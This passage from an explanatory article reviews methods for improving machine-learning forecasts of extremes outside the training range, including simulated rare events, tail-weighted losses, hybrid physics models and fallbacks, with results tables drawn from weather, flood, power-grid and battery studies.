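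Widening the training range spreads the data more thinly, which becomes a serious problem with more inputs. Doubling the range of each of ten variables leaves about one training case in a thousand inside the original range. Widening therefore suits problems where a few variables matter and new data are easy to collect, such as testing a material slightly above its operating temperature. Weather forecasters can't create hotter summers to collect data from. They can add records of strong storms from other oceans, but they have to simulate the other missing extremes.

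### Adding simulated extremes

Mulle and colleagues also trained a network to predict the state of a simulated ten-generator power grid five seconds ahead. Its largest errors came early in each simulation, while the generators were still settling, but about 75% of the training data showed the settled state. The researchers generated about 2 million more unsettled cases and used them in training a second network that corrects the first.

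The extra data reduced the RMSE for generator speed by 24% and the largest error by 51%, compared with a correction trained on the original data. For the generators' angles, the reductions were 20% and 23%. Both versions were tested on the original mix of cases, so the average improved along with the worst case. The angle error, which had grown with each step of a rollout, stayed flat or fell with the extra data. Some of the gain may come simply from having more data, because the study didn't test a correction trained on 2 million additional ordinary cases. The simulator also produced the test data, so it had no error relative to them.

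*TailBooster* (2026) generates artificial extreme flights, filters out impossible ones, and adds the rest to real records. Across six models that predict time in the air, the average error on extreme flights fell from 6.3–9.9 minutes to 2.6–8.6 minutes. Models trained only on artificial data had errors of 10.2–12.2 minutes even with the extra extremes, so the real records were still needed. These errors were measured only on extreme flights, where a model that predicts long flights too often would also do well.

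False alarms depend on how researchers choose the extra cases. Take 100 evenings like the one in the earlier example, 90 of them followed by 30 °C and 10 by 40 °C. If someone adds 80 simulated cases that all end at 40 °C, the average outcome, and with it the forecast, rises from 31 to 35 °C. The forecast is then 5 degrees too low on hot days instead of 9, but 5 degrees too high on all the others, and its expected squared error rises from 9 to 25. Simulating the same evening 80 more times and keeping every outcome would leave the forecast at about 31 °C. A library of simulated heatwaves therefore also needs to include the runs that started similarly but did not produce a heatwave.

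Simulating rare events in the ordinary way takes an enormous amount of computing. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) run 400 copies of PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, through July. At set times, an AI emulator (a fast network trained on 100 years of PlaSim output) forecasts how hot early August will be in each copy. The program duplicates the runs likely to turn hot, stops others, and keeps track of the probabilities.

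For heatwaves over France and the US Midwest, the 400 runs gave accurate frequencies for events as rare as once in 50,000 years. The same number of ordinary runs gave accurate frequencies only for events up to about as rare as once in 50 years. For a once-in-10,000-years heatwave, the method needed less than a hundredth of the computation that ordinary runs would, although by one measure the saving for France was only about tenfold. The emulator alone got the frequencies wrong even for once-a-decade heat, but its forecasts were good enough to rank the runs.

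Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, worked backwards from a chosen outcome. They took Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022, and used gradient descent to adjust the starting weather a thousand times until the forecast storm turned west towards the US coast, as Sandy had in 2012. The storm's pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 for Sandy and 976 in the unaltered forecast. None of 1,000 random adjustments of similar size came close to this result.

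That method gives no probabilities, and its grid is too coarse to show a hurricane's core. It also uses NeuralGCM, a weather model that is partly a neural network trained on ERA5, so a forecaster trained on these storms would reproduce NeuralGCM's extrapolation, right or wrong. When researchers retrained GraphCast on storms with falsely capped rainfall, its forecast for Dubai dropped towards the cap, so errors in simulated extremes can carry over into a forecaster trained on them. Lancelin et al. and Hakim and Agrawal both suggest using their events as training data, but neither team tested this.

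### Choosing inputs that carry over

Data from inside the training range often can't determine how a curve continues outside it, so using knowledge of the process can reduce the error there. Aguilar and colleagues did this by replacing $x$ with $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, and their network continued a sine wave with an error of only 0.3%.

They also tried this on real planets orbiting other stars. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period $T$ to its distance $a$ from a star of mass $M$:

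$$\log T = 1.5\log a - 0.5\log M + \text{constant}.$$

The training data contained 1,881 planets within half the Earth-Sun distance of their star. The test used 481 planets further out.

| Inputs | Model | Error, closer planets | Error, further planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and mass | Neural network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Their logarithms | Neural network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Their logarithms | Straight-line fit | 4.2% | 3.8% |

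The logarithms alone didn't help the network much, because it still failed to continue a straight line beyond the training range. Similarly, in a simulated chemical reaction, adding the correct products of concentrations as inputs reduced a network's error from 24.4% to 16.9%, while a linear fit on those inputs had no error.

A model that assumes the wrong structure can have a small error inside its training range and still have a very large one outside it. For example, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the outcome assumes exponential growth. On data from $x^2$, its error was 3.2% inside the training range, between 1 and 2, but more than 9,999% between 2 and 10.

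Transforming the inputs can reduce the error even when the transformation is slightly wrong. For a function that repeats in every input, features with a frequency 10% too low gave an RMSE of 0.258 outside the training range, compared with 0.008 for the right frequency and 0.554 for untransformed inputs. Inside the range, the wrong frequency scored slightly better than the right one, so someone relying on an ordinary test would have chosen the wrong one. But in a related experiment with four interacting inputs, transforming only some of them raised the RMSE from 0.353 to between 0.503 and 0.599.

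Even with the right features, a model needs enough data to cover the combinations of inputs. Aguilar and colleagues estimate that this takes about $4^d$ cases for $d$ repeating inputs, which is 256 for four inputs and 65,536 for eight.

No such simple law describes the weather, but some transformations still help. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so in a warmer climate the amount of vapour often exceeds anything in the training data. Relative humidity, the amount as a percentage of the maximum, mostly stays within its old range. *CERA* (2025) describes earlier work that substituted relative humidity for the amount of vapour by hand, and presents a network that learns a suitable transformation itself. The network trains on inputs from both the present climate and one 4 degrees warmer, but on outcomes only from the present, so it still needs a simulation to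 supply the warmer inputs.

### Combining a network with physics

Hybrid models combine physical equations with a neural network. NeuralGCM, for example, solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a network for processes such as clouds. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that warmed the sea surface uniformly. With 1 or 2 degrees of warming, NeuralGCM reproduced several well-established responses of the atmosphere. At 4 degrees, its results diverged from what scientists expect based on physics-based models.

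Another hybrid did better. According to *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025), Han et al. (2025), a different team from the Australian one, trained its neural network only on simulations with present-day sea temperatures. The hybrid then ran stably for a decade with seas 4 degrees warmer and accurately reproduced the changes in temperature, circulation and extreme rain. Nobody has observed such a climate, so experiments like these can only check agreement with physics-based models. The two results also show that knowing a model is a hybrid is little help in judging how far it can be trusted outside its training climate.

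Splitting a model into parts that handle different conditions seems to help. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) tests replacements for the radiation calculation in climate models. A classical formula with separate parts for clear and cloudy skies held up best as conditions moved away from the training data, but it was the least accurate on familiar conditions. Using a separate network for each kind of sky recovered much of the accuracy and still generalised better to new seasons than a single network for both. This makes sense if a new season mostly changes how often the sky is cloudy rather than how clouds affect radiation.

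*A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) warns that physical constraints don't guarantee generalisation and can even reduce accuracy or stability. In the flood experiments, for example, the LSTM that had to conserve water underestimated the withheld floods more than the ordinary LSTM did.

### Giving rare cases more weight

Changing the loss, the error measure that training minimises, needs no new data. The crudest version multiplies the squared error of extreme outcomes by a fixed factor. In the two-temperature example, counting every 40 °C day nine times has the same effect as adding the 80 simulated days. The forecast moves to 35 °C, which is too hot on most days.

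Kozerawski and colleagues instead target cases on which the model currently does badly. To the usual loss $\ell$ for a case with absolute error $e$, they add one of two penalties:

$$\text{Kurtosis loss} = \ell + \lambda\left(\frac{e - \mu}{s}\right)^4, \qquad \text{Pareto loss} = \ell + \lambda\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi e}{\eta}\right)^{-(1/\xi + 1)}\right].$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors in the current training batch, and $\xi$ and $\eta$ describe the shape of the errors' tail. The kurtosis loss adds $\lambda$ for an error one standard deviation above the mean and $81\lambda$ for an error three above. The Pareto penalty can't exceed $\lambda$, so it is hardly larger for an extreme error than for a large one.

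The table compares both methods with the unchanged model and with a method that gives more weight to rare outcomes. As before, errors are normalized deviations for electricity and traffic, and final distances for cars.

| Loss | Electricity, mean | Electricity, worst | Traffic, mean | Traffic, worst | Cars, mean | Cars, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.058 | 4.2 | 0.17 | 84 | 0.34 | 11.4 |
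| Kurtosis | 0.057 | 3.3 | 0.20 | 63 | 0.38 | 7.5 |
| Pareto | 0.056 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 90 | 0.33 | 11.0 |
| Rare outcomes weighted | 0.063 | 3.9 | 0.48 | 127 | 0.32 | 10.5 |

Kozerawski and colleagues' kurtosis loss cut the worst error by 21% to 34%, but it raised the mean error by 16% on the traffic dataset and 12% on the cars dataset. Their conclusion that their losses improve the tail without degrading the average therefore holds for the kurtosis loss only on the electricity dataset. Their Pareto loss changed both errors less. Weighting rare outcomes nearly tripled the mean error on traffic and also increased the worst error. They explain that very high weights on a few cases hamper learning on the rest.

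The worst error in each column comes from a single case, so small differences there mean little. None of these scores separates misses from false alarms. Trying to reduce large errors is also risky, because some come from outcomes nobody could have predicted.

Training on the threshold-weighted CRPS does not reward exaggerated forecasts. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) used it to train corrections to two-day-ahead British wind forecasts. Forecasts of strong winds improved, including the probabilities of exceeding high thresholds, but the ordinary CRPS got worse. The corrected forecasts are bell-shaped curves with few adjustable parameters, so fitting the tail better worsens the fit elsewhere. A distribution free to take any shape could fit both moderate and strong winds. The same study proposes training on a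 combination of the ordinary and weighted scores, or combining forecasts from two separately trained models. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) instead tunes the weights and extends the method to neural networks.

Giving extremes more weight doesn't help if the training data contain none. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, add a penalty when the statistics of the model's output, such as how often heavy rain occurs, differ from values supplied in advance. This lets the model generate events more extreme than any in its training data, and they report success on test systems and on adding detail to coarse rainfall maps. But the method needs a source for those statistics, and an error in them would carry over into the forecasts. The frequency of extremes also doesn't determine which weather leads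 to them.

It is also possible to leave the training alone and use an existing ensemble differently. Collard, Gentine and Zheng (2025), in *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction*, convert each of 50 members' temperatures into a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, its rank in the local climate, and combine the scores as

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

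The power mean of an ensemble's members equals the ordinary mean when $p = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. Suppose one ensemble has members at 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.99, and another has all four at 0.7. The ordinary mean is higher for the second ensemble (0.70, against 0.62 for the first), but with $p = 10$ the power mean is higher for the first (0.86, against 0.70 for the second). Seven days ahead, the best $p$ separated hot days from others better than the ordinary mean did, and the advantage grew with the threshold. Taking the maximum would have caused too many false alarms. The ordinary mean is a weak baseline here, because the obvious way to use an ensemble is to count the members above the threshold.

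### Falling back outside the training data

Sometimes the best use of a network at the edge is not to use it. This is easiest when the network only corrects a physical model:

$$\text{forecast}(x) = \text{physical model}(x) + w(x) \times \text{learned correction}(x).$$

The weight $w(x)$ is 1 inside the training data and falls towards 0 outside, where the physical model takes over.

Gesner, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Data-Driven Error Compensation for a Battery Model*, tested this on electric car battery voltage. They trained a network on about 142 hours of driving to correct a simple circuit model, then evaluated the network on five drives chosen near the edge of the data. They compared the convex hull with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a more flexible boundary, much as a density threshold does. The RMSE and the largest error in the table are on different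 scales.

| Model | RMSE | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model alone | 0.56 | 0.0159 |
| Correction applied everywhere | 0.37 | 0.0167 |
| Correction limited by the flexible boundary | 0.38 | 0.0152 |
| Correction limited by the convex hull | 0.51 | 0.0158 |

The unrestricted correction cut the RMSE by a third but made the largest error 5% worse than with no correction. The flexible boundary kept nearly all of the gain in RMSE and brought the largest error below that of the physical model. The convex hull lost about three quarters of the gain, because the network was still accurate some way outside the hull. These are averages over only five drives, and the differences in the largest error are small.

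The formula that Gesner and colleagues print for the fade halves the correction just outside the boundary and then restores it further out, which is the opposite of what they describe. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the results in the table don't come from a true fade.

Their simpler example supports the idea more clearly. They trained networks on 20 points from each of ten random functions and tested them over an area about three times as large as the hull. Setting the output to zero outside the flexible boundary cut the RMSE by 46%, from 2.77 to 1.50 (the paper reports 78.7%, which doesn't match its own RMSEs). Using the hull as the boundary instead gave an RMSE of 1.74. Zero was a sensible fallback because the functions were centred near zero, but a poor fallback could easily do worse than the network.

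A fallback can be essential when the network's output feeds back into its input. *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* (2022) adds learned corrections to a coarse climate model. Correcting the wind made temperature errors grow quickly within seven days, and the simulation eventually became unstable. The researchers worried that corrections in unfamiliar states were pushing the model further from the training data. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (2022) then limited the corrections in such states. The model stayed stable with the wind corrections, and its simulated temperature and rainfall became more accurate.

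Limiting the size of a correction is a cruder safeguard. Mulle and colleagues trained small networks to correct their main network where its error was largest. Without a limit, some corrections were orders of magnitude too large on slightly different inputs. They then set the limit to the largest error they had seen. The correction reduced the largest error by 93% on the data used to build it, but by only 11% on new data, where that error was nine times as high. Training the correction on 50,000 new points from the same small area reduced the largest error on the new data by 58%.

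### Which remedy fits which cause

A model's error on the extreme cases in its training data helps narrow down why it fails at the edge. If it does badly even on those cases, as the Swiss flood networks did, either they count too little in training or the network can't produce such extreme values. If it fits them well but fails just beyond them, nothing in training determined what it should forecast there.

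| Cause | Remedy that addresses it | Main risk or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Too few similar cases | Wider training range, simulated events | Thinner data elsewhere, errors in the simulation |
| Rare cases count too little in training | Tail-weighted loss | Worse ordinary forecasts, false alarms if the weights depend on the outcome |
| Several continuations fit the data | Transformed inputs, physical equations | Wrong structure can be worse than none |
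| The network's output levels off | Hybrid without the same ceiling | Extra weight on large errors barely raised the LSTM's flood forecasts |
| A rollout drifts into unfamiliar states | Limit on the learned part, training cases from those states | A boundary drawn too tightly discards good corrections |
| The training data understate extremes | Better reference data | More weight on the same cases teaches the same error |
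| The outcome is unpredictable | Ensemble with reliable probabilities | The best single forecast will still be too mild on record days |
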